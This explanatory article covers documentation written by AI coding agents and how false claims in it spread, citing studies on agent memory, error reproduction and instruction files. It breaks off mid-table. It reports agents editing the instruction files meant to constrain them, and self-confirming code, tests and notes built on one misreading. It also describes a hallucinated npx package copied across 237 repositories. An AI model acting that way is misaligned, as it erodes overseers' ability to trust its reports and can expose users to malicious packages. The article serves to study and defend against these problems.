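# Documentation written by AI agents, and how to verify agents' work independently

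## The documents agents write and read

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps by calling tools. It opens files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Agents write code and many of the documents that accompany it, such as working instructions, plans and progress logs. Later agents read these documents and build on them, so a mistake in one can misguide new work. People who run agents or have to judge what they built therefore need to find where the documents don't match the software, and to get evidence about the software from a source other than the agent that wrote it.

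### How an agent works, and what it loses

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. A program around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends its output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. That message, typically a line reporting that the requested change is in place, ends the turn.

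Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent's only information about the job is in that prompt, which has a maximum length. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Bolin points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which could fill the window. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, the replacement was a summary written by the model; it now includes an encrypted item that users cannot inspect. Late in a long task, an agent may therefore be working from a condensed account of its own earlier steps.

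A session is one continuous run of an agent. Its prompt does not carry over to the next session, and running the model does not train it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh context window. If an agent finds out in one session that the tests need a local database, it will have to find that out again in the next unless somebody wrote it down.

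Agents write things down, and their developers design for it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* describes Anthropic's scheme for long jobs, in which one agent prepares the project and another makes a little progress in each session, leaving files for the next. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, lists those files: a list of features, a progress file, a repository (the project's code with its history of changes), a start-up script, and flags that record whether each feature passes its tests. The coding agent starts each session by finding its folder and reading the progress file. The flags were set earlier, so they may not match how the features behave now.

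An OpenAI team took the practice about as far as it can go. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months in which the team built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex produced about a million lines, including the documentation and the first version of the file that tells Codex how to work in the repository. Lopopolo writes that anything the agent cannot reach while it runs "effectively doesn't exist", and the team moved more and more of its knowledge from chat threads and people's heads into files. This is a company's account of its own product, and it shows what is possible, which may be far from typical.

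### Four kinds of document

An instruction file tells agents how to work in a repository, and the agent's software loads it when a session starts. The most widespread format has the file name AGENTS.md; its website, also called AGENTS.md, claims use by more than 60,000 open-source projects. Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md. Two lines from the website's sample, for a JavaScript project:

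```
- Run tests: `pnpm test`
- Single quotes, no semicolons
```

Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as a file that the user writes, but it also offers a command that has Claude read the code and draft the file. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories for *Agent READMEs* (2025). The typical file was a few hundred words long and grew through frequent small additions, while deletions were less common. Test procedures (75.9%) and software architecture (68.1%) were among the most common subjects, while security (14.8%) was rare. Files that only grow tend to keep rules that no longer hold. Partly for this reason, Lopopolo's team cut its one large instruction file to about 100 lines that point to other documents.

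Working notes are the plans, progress logs and summaries that an agent writes for itself or for the next agent. An invented example, from an online shop:

```
Done: refunds go back to the card that paid. All 14 tests pass.
Next: partial refunds. Decided to round down to whole cents.
```

Such notes can be elaborate. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends a set format for plans and a passage in AGENTS.md that tells the agent when to write one. It reports that a very similar document kept Codex working for more than seven hours from a single prompt. Lopopolo's team stored its larger plans in the repository, with logs of progress and decisions. Claude Code, without being asked, records corrections, preferences, and project decisions that it could not work out from the code. It loads the index of those notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of every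 conversation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced another service that goes through past sessions on a schedule and revises the stored notes, with or without a person's review.

A skill file holds a reusable procedure for a certain kind of task. In the format that Agent Skills' *Specification* lays down, a skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a few lines of metadata and continues with the instructions. Anthropic advises users to move any procedure of several steps out of CLAUDE.md and into a skill, because a skill loads only when the user calls it or the agent judges it relevant. Again for the shop:

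```
description: Use when a change adds or removes a database column
Write the migration first, then run it on a copy of the data.
```

A specification states what the software must do:

```
A customer may return an item within 30 days of delivery.
The refund goes to the card that paid for the item.
```

### Describing and prescribing

Sooner or later a document and the code disagree, and somebody has to decide which to change. The document is wrong if it describes what the software does, while the code is wrong if the document prescribes what the software should do. The decision is easy for a progress log, which is descriptive, and for a specification, which is prescriptive.

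Instruction files mix prescriptions and descriptions, often in neighbouring lines. Anthropic's own examples of good instructions include "Use 2-space indentation", which is a prescription, and "API handlers live in src/api/handlers/", which could be either. (An API handler is code that answers requests from other programs.) If an agent finds a handler in another folder, the project may have moved its handlers and left the line out of date, or an earlier agent may have put this one in the wrong place. The agent cannot tell which from the wording alone. Someone has to know who wrote the line and why.

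Working notes can be ambiguous in the same way. "Decided to round down to whole cents" records a choice an agent made, but a later agent can easily take it for a requirement, even though the shop's owners never asked for it. Specifications can cause similar confusion. If an agent reads the existing code and writes "requirements" from it, those requirements describe what the code does but are worded as what it should do. Any fault copied from the code becomes a requirement, and the code will pass a check against it.

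Such a check needs what software testers call an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed output is correct. An oracle can be an expected value in a test, a second program that does the same job, or a person who knows the business. Running a program shows only what it does. If a customer asks for a refund on day 31 and the shop's software refuses, an oracle is needed to determine whether the refusal was correct.

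Where the oracle got that fact matters as much as the verdict. Suppose the agent that builds the refund feature (the builder) misreads the rule and counts the 30 days from the order instead of from delivery. It writes the code that way, then a test with the same dates, then a note that the feature works. The test passes, but the agreement between code, test and note adds no evidence that the feature is correct, because all three came from the same misreading. An independent source of truth is evidence about correct behaviour that does not come from the builder's work or its reading of the task. Examples are the returns policy on the shop's website, if the builder did not write it, and the records of staff who handled late returns before the software existed. A test in working code can be less independent than a sentence in a contract, because independence depends on where the evidence came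 from, not on its form.

### What agents do with these documents

In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) were the first to measure how often agents read such files compared with everything else they read. They used two public collections. The first holds recordings of real work sessions that developers chose to share. They extracted 94,813 events from 557 of these sessions. Of those events, 3,033 involved a document, and a little over half of the sessions had at least one such event. The second collection holds 33,097 pull requests by agents, which are proposed sets of changes that a project can accept or reject.

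Most document events in the sessions involved documents meant for agents. Instruction files, which in this study include skill files, accounted for 35.4% of the events and working notes for 25.1%, a total of 60.5%. API references, the focus of most earlier research on software documentation, accounted for 1.3%.

| Kind of document | Read or searched | Created or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, including skill files | 545 | 526 |
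| Working notes | 382 | 367 |
| Task and requirements documents | 129 | 170 |
| Interface references | 37 | 3 |
| All documents | 1,615 | 1,401 |

Gao and Chen first sorted documents by file name and folder, which left 54% of the document events in a residual group. They then had a language model label the unclear paths, and found that working notes were a large category they had not anticipated. No person has checked the labels, so the 25.1% figure is provisional. The sample also overrepresents sessions from the less common agents. When Gao and Chen reweighted the sessions to correct for this, the agent-facing share fell from 60.5% to 55.1% overall. It fell from 57.4% to 50.1% for reading but rose from 63.7% to 66.3% for writing.

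The method also undercounts some documents, because it rarely registers one unless a tool call opens, searches or changes a file in the repository. It misses web pages, comments inside the code, and the copy of AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the software loads automatically at the start of a session. Agents' exposure to instruction files must therefore be higher than the table shows.

Agents wrote to documents 0.87 times as often as they read them. They wrote to instruction files and working notes about as often as they read them, and they wrote to task and requirements documents, the nearest thing in the study to specifications, more often than they read them. Some of that writing may just be ticking off finished items, but agents do edit the files that are supposed to constrain them. In the pull requests, when code and documents changed in separate commits (a commit is one recorded step in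 a project's history), the code came first in 82.5% of cases. Text that an agent adds after the code is more likely to describe what the agent built than to have guided it.

Gao and Chen also looked for agents that checked code against a document, meaning that they read the document and then ran a test or a build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program). They found no cases under a strict version of that pattern, though a test did follow within the next three events in 0.5% of consultations, compared with 2.2% at other moments in the same sessions. After adjustment for the stage of the work, the position in the session, the session's length and the type of agent, the odds of a test soon after a consultation were 0.39 times the odds elsewhere (95% interval 0.25 to 0.60). For builds, the odds were 0.25 times those elsewhere.

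The finding does not show that reading a document makes agents careless, because three events is a short window and reads tend to come in runs, with one document leading to another or to a stretch of reasoning. An agent may compare code with a document within that reasoning, where no tool call records it. Gao and Chen suggest that agents may also skip the prose because the test suite is an easier way to check correctness. That would be reassuring only where the tests come from a better source than the document. Still, no recorded behaviour supports relying on agents to catch a false statement at the moment they read it.

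Gao and Chen leave open whether reading documentation leads agents to change code. Agents edited code about as often after reading documentation as at other times, with a ratio of 1.05, but the adjusted model put the odds at 1.33. After a failed test, a failed build or a tool error, agents seldom turned to documentation first. They did so in 5.4% of 2,034 episodes, and in 19.9% they tried the same thing again.

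Agents also edited their own instructions in the pull requests. They changed AGENTS.md in 692 pull requests (about 2% of the total) and CLAUDE.md in 362 (about 1%), so both were among the documents agents changed most often. A few large projects may heavily influence these numbers, since ten repositories supplied 44.7% of all the pull requests. But an edit to an instruction file affects more later work than most edits do, because once a project accepts it, the new text loads at the start of later sessions there, whatever their task.

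## How an agent's mistake comes back to it as documentation

A loop forms when agents treat agents' earlier claims as documentation and base new claims on them. It takes only one agent that writes something false and a later agent that has no reason to doubt it.

In the invented online shop, the agent that built partial refunds left the note "Decided to round down to whole cents", a choice of its own. A second session loads the note and adds store credit. It rounds the same way and writes a test that expects 6.66 for a third of 20.00, where ordinary rounding gives 6.67. In a third session, an agent tidies the documentation. It finds a note, two pieces of code and a passing test that all agree, so it adds a line to AGENTS.md:

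```
All refunds and credits round down to whole cents.
```

The new line omits the word "Decided", which was the only hint that an agent had made the choice. A fourth session loads the line when it starts, finds older gift-card refund code that rounds to the nearest cent, and "corrects" it, which removes the only code that rounded differently. Each session acted reasonably on what it had read, but everything in the repository about rounding now goes back to one guess.

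A false claim in an agent's documentation can return in three ways. Until someone corrects it, an agent in a later session may read it and follow it. Someone may also copy the file to another repository, where a correction to the original doesn't reach it. Even after someone corrects or deletes the original claim, the code, tests and logs based on it may remain, and an agent that summarises them may write the claim again.

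### Direct reuse

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents learn from their own past work. The study used three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks, with the answers given at the time, and used them as examples. The researchers varied which finished tasks were stored.

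| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, although the difference on network attacks was negligible. Agents did best in all three cases when they stored only work that matched a known answer. That condition stood in for a careful human reviewer, and few software projects have known answers to compare against. Approval by a language model is closer to what a project could use. Storing only the work that the model approved nearly doubled the score on health records, but the driving agent scored lower than it did with only its starting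 memory.

The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agents' output tended to resemble the stored output. To find out how much errors in the store mattered, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but with correct answers in them. The agent that used its own answers immediately did worse than this corrected version. The gap widened when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's approval, and it closed when the agent stored only correct work. This is stronger evidence than the table because only the correctness of the answers changed.

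Deleting old records helped only if the judge was good. The network agent's score rose from 63.3% to 67.7% after deleting records that had given poor results on later tasks, as measured against known answers. When a language model judged what to store and what to delete, the same policy lowered the score from 60.7% to 53.1%, perhaps because the model discarded good examples.

These stores held worked examples, while project notes consist of statements. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied written memory in an assistant that answers questions about long conversations that include pictures. They could trace 394 of its 467 wrong answers to a stage of the process. In 62% of those, the assistant had gone wrong before the answering stage, by recording a fact wrongly, losing it in an update, or failing to retrieve it properly. When they planted errors in the memory, the assistant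 could retrieve a faulty record and quote it as evidence, and the damage was greatest where no other record held the same fact. An agent that cites a project note has therefore shown only where it read the claim, and the claim may still be false.

Rewriting notes can also remove correct information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model rewrote all the accumulated notes after each task. At step 60 the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the model had cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no notes. The paper calls this context collapse. It is one case from one system, chosen because it was dramatic, but any agent that condenses a document can lose detail in the same way. If the agent keeps a rule but drops the condition under which it held,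 the remaining line is false even though every earlier version was true.

Their remedy is to keep the notes as separate, numbered entries. A model proposes additions or changes to single entries, and an ordinary program merges them, so no step rewrites the whole. This protects entries from accidental loss but doesn't make them true. On tasks where the agent could see whether its code ran but had no access to correct answers, the method raised the average score from 42.4% to 57.2%. On a financial data labelling task, where the agent had no such signal, notes it built up as it worked lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%, though they still helped on a second financial task. Zhang and colleagues warn that misleading signals can pollute the notes when reliable feedback is missing.

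### Copying between projects

The best-documented case of a copied mistake is an instruction to run a software package that did not exist. JavaScript programmers share code through a public registry called npm, and the command `npx` downloads a package from it and runs it. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, reports finding more than 200 GitHub repositories with instructions to run a package named react-codeshift, which nobody had ever published. He concludes that a language model had blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

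He traced the name to a single commit of 17 October 2025 in a public collection of agent plugins. The commit added 47 skill files written by a language model, with no sign that a person had reviewed them, and at least two contained the command. About 100 of the later repositories were forks, which are complete copies of a project made through GitHub, with the file still at its original path. One user copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Others moved it to new folders, translated it into Japanese, or replaced `npx` with `bunx`, an equivalent command, but kept the invented name. By the time Eriksen registered the name himself, on 14 January 2026, the number of repositories with the name had reached 237.

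Anyone else could have registered the package name first and put harmful code behind it. Eriksen published an empty package and watched the downloads. It had about 74 on the first day, which is normal because registries and security scanners fetch every new package. He says downloads of such a package then usually drop to zero. This one had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days, which he attributes to agents following the skill files.

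That attribution is an inference, because a download count doesn't show who ran the command. A late scanner, or a developer who pasted the command from the file, would add to the count in the same way. Eriksen's employer, Aikido, sells security tools and gains from the alarming reading. The history of the file is better supported, since anyone can inspect the commits. Eriksen himself calls the spread shallow. It reached no major repository, and he reports no harm.

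The case also shows how a registry check can stop working. Before 14 January, looking up the name would have exposed the mistake. After that date, the lookup finds a package, as it would have if an attacker had registered the name. A later agent could then remove a correct warning from a document because the package "exists". Eriksen therefore advises checking who published a package as well as whether it exists.

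Skill files spread easily because people share them by copying folders. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 of them from public repositories and found only 1,877,981 distinct texts. There is no central registry to send out a correction. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same gap in a marketplace with over 2 million listings, where people copy and modify files with no record linking the copies to the original.

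*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the commit histories behind the GitSkills collection to trace who copied from whom in 2,193,119 cases of a repository acquiring a skill. Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. When one of a group of identical copies changed, all the others moved to the same new version in 11.1% of cases, and almost never when the copies had different owners. For comparison, Seddik cites a study of copied code files in which 47% to 84% took up security fixes from the original. The two studies measured different kinds of change, and an owner may have good reason to ignore an edit. Still, someone who corrects a skill at its source should expect most copies to stay unchanged.

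People mostly copied whole collections of skills, and almost all copies came from a few repositories. That pattern matches react-codeshift, though Seddik excluded forks and so would have missed much of that case. Copying whole collections also means that a reader can acquire a false line without choosing the file that holds it. Popularity was a poor guide to which repositories to review. In a test on later data, reviewing the 100 repositories that Seddik's model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. A skill is "high-risk" if it can do something dangerous, such as run bundled programs. Seddik did not measure whether the skills' statements were true.

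### Reproduction after a deletion

Suppose the shop's owner notices the line about rounding in AGENTS.md and deletes it. The code still rounds down, the tests still check for that, and the progress log contains an entry about a gift-card "fix". The next agent to document how the shop handles money will probably write the line again.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and describes how it happens. An agent loads a stored rule that contains an error and follows it during a task, leaving a record of its actions and results. Later, a model reads a batch of such records, without seeing the old rule, and extracts a new rule with the same error. Deleting the first rule changes neither the records nor any rules already derived from them.

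They break one turn of the chain into three probabilities:

- *q*, the chance that the batch of records includes at least one made under a faulty rule
- *α*, the chance that the new rule is faulty when the batch does include one
- *η*, the chance that the faulty new rule then enters the store

The chance of storing a faulty rule that has a faulty ancestor is *q* × *α* × *η*. With invented values of 40%, 30% and 50%, it would be 6% for each new rule. A project can bring *q* to zero by keeping affected records out of the batch, or *η* to zero by rejecting every faulty candidate. Deleting the old rule stops new records from forming under it, but doesn't bring *q* or *η* to zero.

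Wang and colleagues then compared four designs for an agent's memory. The first keeps only records of past runs, the second keeps only the rules, summaries and skills extracted from them, and the third keeps both. The fourth is their own design, Anti-Persistence. It keeps the records, and a model can use them to write guidance for a single task, which is thrown away afterwards. A selector learns from past results whether to write guidance and which kind.

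The study ran three open-weight models on three sets of text-based tasks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and was then tested, with its memory frozen, on tasks it had not practised.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Records | Rules | Records and rules | Records, temporary guidance |
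|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
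| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Adding rules to the records lowered success in seven of the nine settings. With Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, the agent with both records and rules did worse than the agent with no memory. Temporary guidance did best overall, averaging 59.9% against 53.5% for records alone. It also needed slightly fewer model calls per task on average (about 9.3 against 9.5).

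It did not score highest in every test. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, keeping both records and rules scored higher, 56.3% to 54.1%. With Gemma on ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes itself comments on its failures, scored 98.0% against 97.3%. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The model that was strongest of the three on most of these tasks seems to have been hurt least by stored rules.

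The comparison with the other designs doesn't isolate the effect of discarding guidance, since only Anti-Persistence has the selector. In a separate test that comes closer, agents wrote guidance in the same way and either stored it for later tasks or discarded it. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen's rose by 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points, respectively.

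These results show that stored rules can do harm, but not that the harm came through reproduction, because an agent that loads a bad rule directly would also do worse. Some of the harm may not come from false rules at all. On ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout averaged 1.15 model calls per task with records and rules, compared with 5.25 with records alone, so it seems to have stopped almost at once. Wang and colleagues call the pattern consistent with premature stopping and leave the cause open.

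Wang and colleagues' direct evidence for reproduction is a correlation. They flagged a rule as suspect if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. New rules with a suspect ancestor were themselves suspect more often in most of six settings, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. But a hard kind of task could produce the same result, because agents would fail at it whatever they read, and both the old and new rules for it would look suspect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had neither the group sizes nor a usable measure of uncertainty for these figures. Reproduction is therefore plausible, but the evidence is only suggestive, and nobody has measured how often it happens in a software project.

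Correct written rules can still help an agent, but even approved rules can make it perform worse. In a small test on 30 tasks, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen either correct or deliberately wrong skills. Success was 23% with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones, though the difference between wrong skills and none is only about one task. In another test, a stronger model approved each skill before it entered the store. This raised the rules-only design from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop, but adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence lowered it from 56.0% to 44.0%.

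In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler part of the problem, whether a deleted fact survives in a summary. They gave an agent a made-up code, built a summary that included it, deleted the original record and asked for the code. A small model returned it in about two thirds of cases, while agents that had never received the code never produced it. When the code survived only as separate parts, with a known rule for joining them, three models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases. The models no longer recovered the code once the deletion also covered every summary whose recorded sources included the original record.

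The text was bound to survive in that experiment because the summary repeated its sources word for word. More usefully, the experiment showed that a complete list of each item's sources made the deletion work. Few memory systems act on such a list. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the usual methods of forgetting edit one copy of a record and leave the summaries derived from it unchanged.

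### How wrong lines accumulate

A simple model shows how errors entering and leaving a set of documents add up. The numbers here are illustrative, as nobody has measured these rates in real projects. Suppose that in each session a correct line turns wrong with chance *a*, because the code changes or an agent rewrites the line badly, and that a wrong line gets repaired with chance *r*. If *w* is the share of lines that are wrong, the share after one more session is

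*w* + *a*(1 − *w*) − *rw*

The share of wrong lines, *w*, stops changing when new errors balance repairs, so *a*(1 − *w*) = *rw* and *w* = *a*/(*a* + *r*). With *a* = 1% and *r* = 9%, one line in ten is wrong in the long run. If the repair rate falls to 1%, half the lines are wrong, even though agents make new mistakes at the same rate.

In a self-referential loop, wrong lines also lead to new ones. To model this, let the chance that a correct line turns wrong be 1% plus 5% of the wrong share. With *r* = 9%, the wrong share now settles at about 17%.

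| Share of wrong lines | *r* = 9% | *r* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 sessions, starting from none | 7% | 9% |
| After 100 sessions | 10% | 43% |
| In the long run | 10% | 50% |
| In the long run, if wrong lines breed others | 17% | 84% |
| The same, if all other new errors then stop | 0% | 80% |

After ten sessions, a project that repairs its documents looks much like one that hardly repairs them, but by session 100 the two differ greatly. A team that judges its practice by the first few weeks could therefore miss the problem.

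The last row shows the effect of wrong lines producing more wrong lines. If agents stopped making fresh mistakes, wrong lines would arise only from other wrong lines. The errors would die out if sessions repaired them faster than they spread (9% against 5%), but would persist indefinitely if repair were slower. Models that make fewer errors would not clean up a project where repair is too slow. Somebody would have to raise the repair rate or stop agents from deriving documents from one another.

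The model treats all lines and sessions alike, but in real projects they differ. A wrong line in AGENTS.md loads in every session, so it can lead to more new wrong lines than a wrong line in a forgotten plan can. The lines that get repaired also tend to be those that cause visible failures, and a one-cent rounding error may not cause a visible failure for years.

### Fewer people to notice

Fixing documentation has traditionally depended on complaints from readers. *Who Tells the Documentation Team?* (Bhat and Guo, 2026) describes how this works for programming interfaces. A developer follows the instructions, finds that they fail, and reports the fault or asks about it on a public forum. The documentation's maintainers see this and correct the text. Bhat and Guo call this a balancing loop, since an error sets off the activity that removes it.

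When an agent reads the text in the developer's place, much of that activity stops. The agent works around the fault or writes faulty code, and nobody files a report. The maintainers then see fewer complaints and may conclude that the text is good. If they do less upkeep as a result, the text gets worse while agents keep using it, which creates a reinforcing loop. Bhat and Guo suggest a second loop, through training, in which code written from poor documentation could teach future models the same errors. In the illustrative model, errors and the failure to repair them would then grow together.

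This two-page position paper cites studies in which developers used language models instead of documentation or forums, but it doesn't measure whether repairs fell or quality declined. Agents can also file reports if someone tells them to. Still, the argument applies with some force to working notes, because people may never have read them. Without complaints from readers, a project's notes start with a low repair rate unless someone deliberately sets up a check.

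Bhat and Guo propose that makers of coding assistants tell maintainers which documentation pages their agents retrieved before developers rejected the resulting code. If code is often rejected after agents retrieve the same page, that page may be faulty. But the makers may consider this data proprietary, and it could reveal what individual developers were working on. A team that runs its own agents can collect the same information without these obstacles if it keeps transcripts, the records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results.

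### Tracing a claim to its first appearance

A suspect claim has a history, and the version control program Git holds much of it. For the shop's rounding rule, this command lists, oldest first, the commits that changed how often a phrase occurs in the files:

```
git log --all --reverse -S "round down"
```

Agents reword sentences, so it helps to repeat the search with whatever is least likely to change, such as a function name, a number or a package name. In the shop's case, a search for `6.66` would find the test, and that session's notes would lead back to "Decided to round down".

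The oldest commit needs reading in full because it shows what else was added with the claim, and sometimes includes a ticket or a message from a person. A commit that adds dozens of generated files at once, like the one behind react-codeshift, suggests that nobody examined each line. If the commit gives no grounds for the claim, the transcript of that session may show what the agent had read before it wrote the line. The trail should end in the owner's decision, a contract, or the output of a command, not in an agent's statement. The rounding rule's trail ends in an agent's choice, so the rule has no authority until the owner confirms it.

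If the line came in with a copied file, the first commit that contains it shows only when it arrived in the repository. Searching the history of other public repositories can trace it further back, but this is better for dating copies than for identifying their sources. Seddik tested this method on 1,534 skill folders for which an installer program had recorded the true source and date. The reconstructed date was within a week of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, but the method identified the recorded source in only 26.7%. When it got the source wrong, it had usually picked a large collection that also held the file. Even if many people copied from that collection, the mistake may have come from somewhere else.

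It also matters whether the claim was wrong from the start or a later edit made it wrong. To find out, Jiang and colleagues' procedure checks whether the needed fact is in the records the agent used, then in other records, then in earlier versions. If it is in none of them, the procedure goes back to the original conversation. For project documents, the order is the current line, the neighbouring documents, the older versions and finally the material the line was based on. Restoring an older version may be enough if that version was right, but if every version was wrong, the documents can't supply the correction.

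Finding where the claim originated doesn't remove what was derived from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends identifying everything derived from the bad record, invalidating it, removing cached copies and rebuilding the rest from sources that are still valid. It also warns that a task can succeed while a deleted fact still influences the answer. For the shop, this means checking the store-credit code, the test, the AGENTS.md line and the gift-card change. If the AGENTS.md line comes back a few sessions later, the commit that restores it will help show which derived item the search missed.

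Documents that agree may have one origin, as the shop's code, test and note did. The clearest sign of a common origin is a shared mistake, because independent writers rarely invent the same false detail. The 237 repositories shared a package name that had never existed, and neither the translation nor the switch to `bunx` changed it. Other signs are a recurring unusual phrase or arbitrary number, and documents that cite only one another. If every document appeared after the same commit and none cites an earlier source, they probably derive from that commit.

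Differences between documents don't prove that they are independent. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* retells the react-codeshift story and credits Eriksen, but changes the order of events. In its version, the name spread to 237 repositories within weeks after he registered it, whereas he wrote that it was already in the 237 repositories before he did. Both accounts rest on Eriksen's post and the commits it points to, so the discrepancy isn't a sign of separate reporting.

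## Deciding what agents should write down

Any document an agent writes can carry a false claim into later sessions, so a team has to decide which documents are worth that risk. Banning them all is hardly practical, because agents need some of them to continue unfinished work in later sessions.

### The case for letting agents write

People often neglect documentation, and a language model can update it at any hour for very little money. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) makes this case for a personal wiki built from raw sources, such as articles and data files, which the model reads but never changes. The model writes and maintains all the wiki's pages, following an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. It may change 10 to 15 pages for one new source. Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, whereas a model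 doesn't get bored and brings the cost of upkeep close to zero.

Keeping the sources unaltered is the best part of the design, because anyone can check a page against them or rebuild it from them. Karpathy also recommends filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages, which can lead the model to build on its own earlier answers. He reads the updates himself and has the model look for contradictions from time to time. A commenter on the note, lidorshimoni, asked how to stop invented facts from becoming accepted over many rewrites, and suggested tying each claim to an exact quotation from the raw files. The note describes a pattern but includes no measurements. The pattern would also be harder to apply to a software project, because the main source is the code, which keeps changing after the pages about it are written.

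Many projects already give their agents written instructions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder of 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active repositories (26.3%). Of the 2,388 repositories with both files, 598 had different content in each, so their developers have two texts to keep current. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had revised 67.0% of the Claude Code files over several commits. These figures don't measure whether the files improve the agents' work.

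### Whether instruction files help

The most direct test is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which gave real programming tasks to four agents: Claude Code, Qwen Code, and Codex with two different models. For 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction file, the agents worked either without one or with one they had generated by their makers' recommended method. Another 138 tasks came from 12 less popular projects whose developers had added their own instruction file, so the agents were also tested with that file. An agent succeeded if its change passed all the tests for the task.

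| Instruction file, compared with none | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated, less popular projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developer's, less popular projects | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

Neither kind of file had a significant effect on success, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of file had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Based on the averages, the gap was about 4.4 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives 7%.

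Gloaguen and colleagues looked for the reason in the transcripts. Agents followed concrete instructions. They used uv, a package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Overviews of the code didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner, yet three of the four models included one in nearly every file they generated. Files from stronger models did no better overall. The researchers advise against generated files for now, and would limit human-written ones to necessary instructions that aren't already in the README, the project's general introduction.

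Because agents follow these instructions so closely, a wrong line can do a lot of harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller experiment with newer models, also found no measurable effect on correctness. It compared three conditions on tasks from three Python projects: no instructions, the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a folder of wiki pages that the agent could open at any time. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, with three attempts per task under each condition.

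| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

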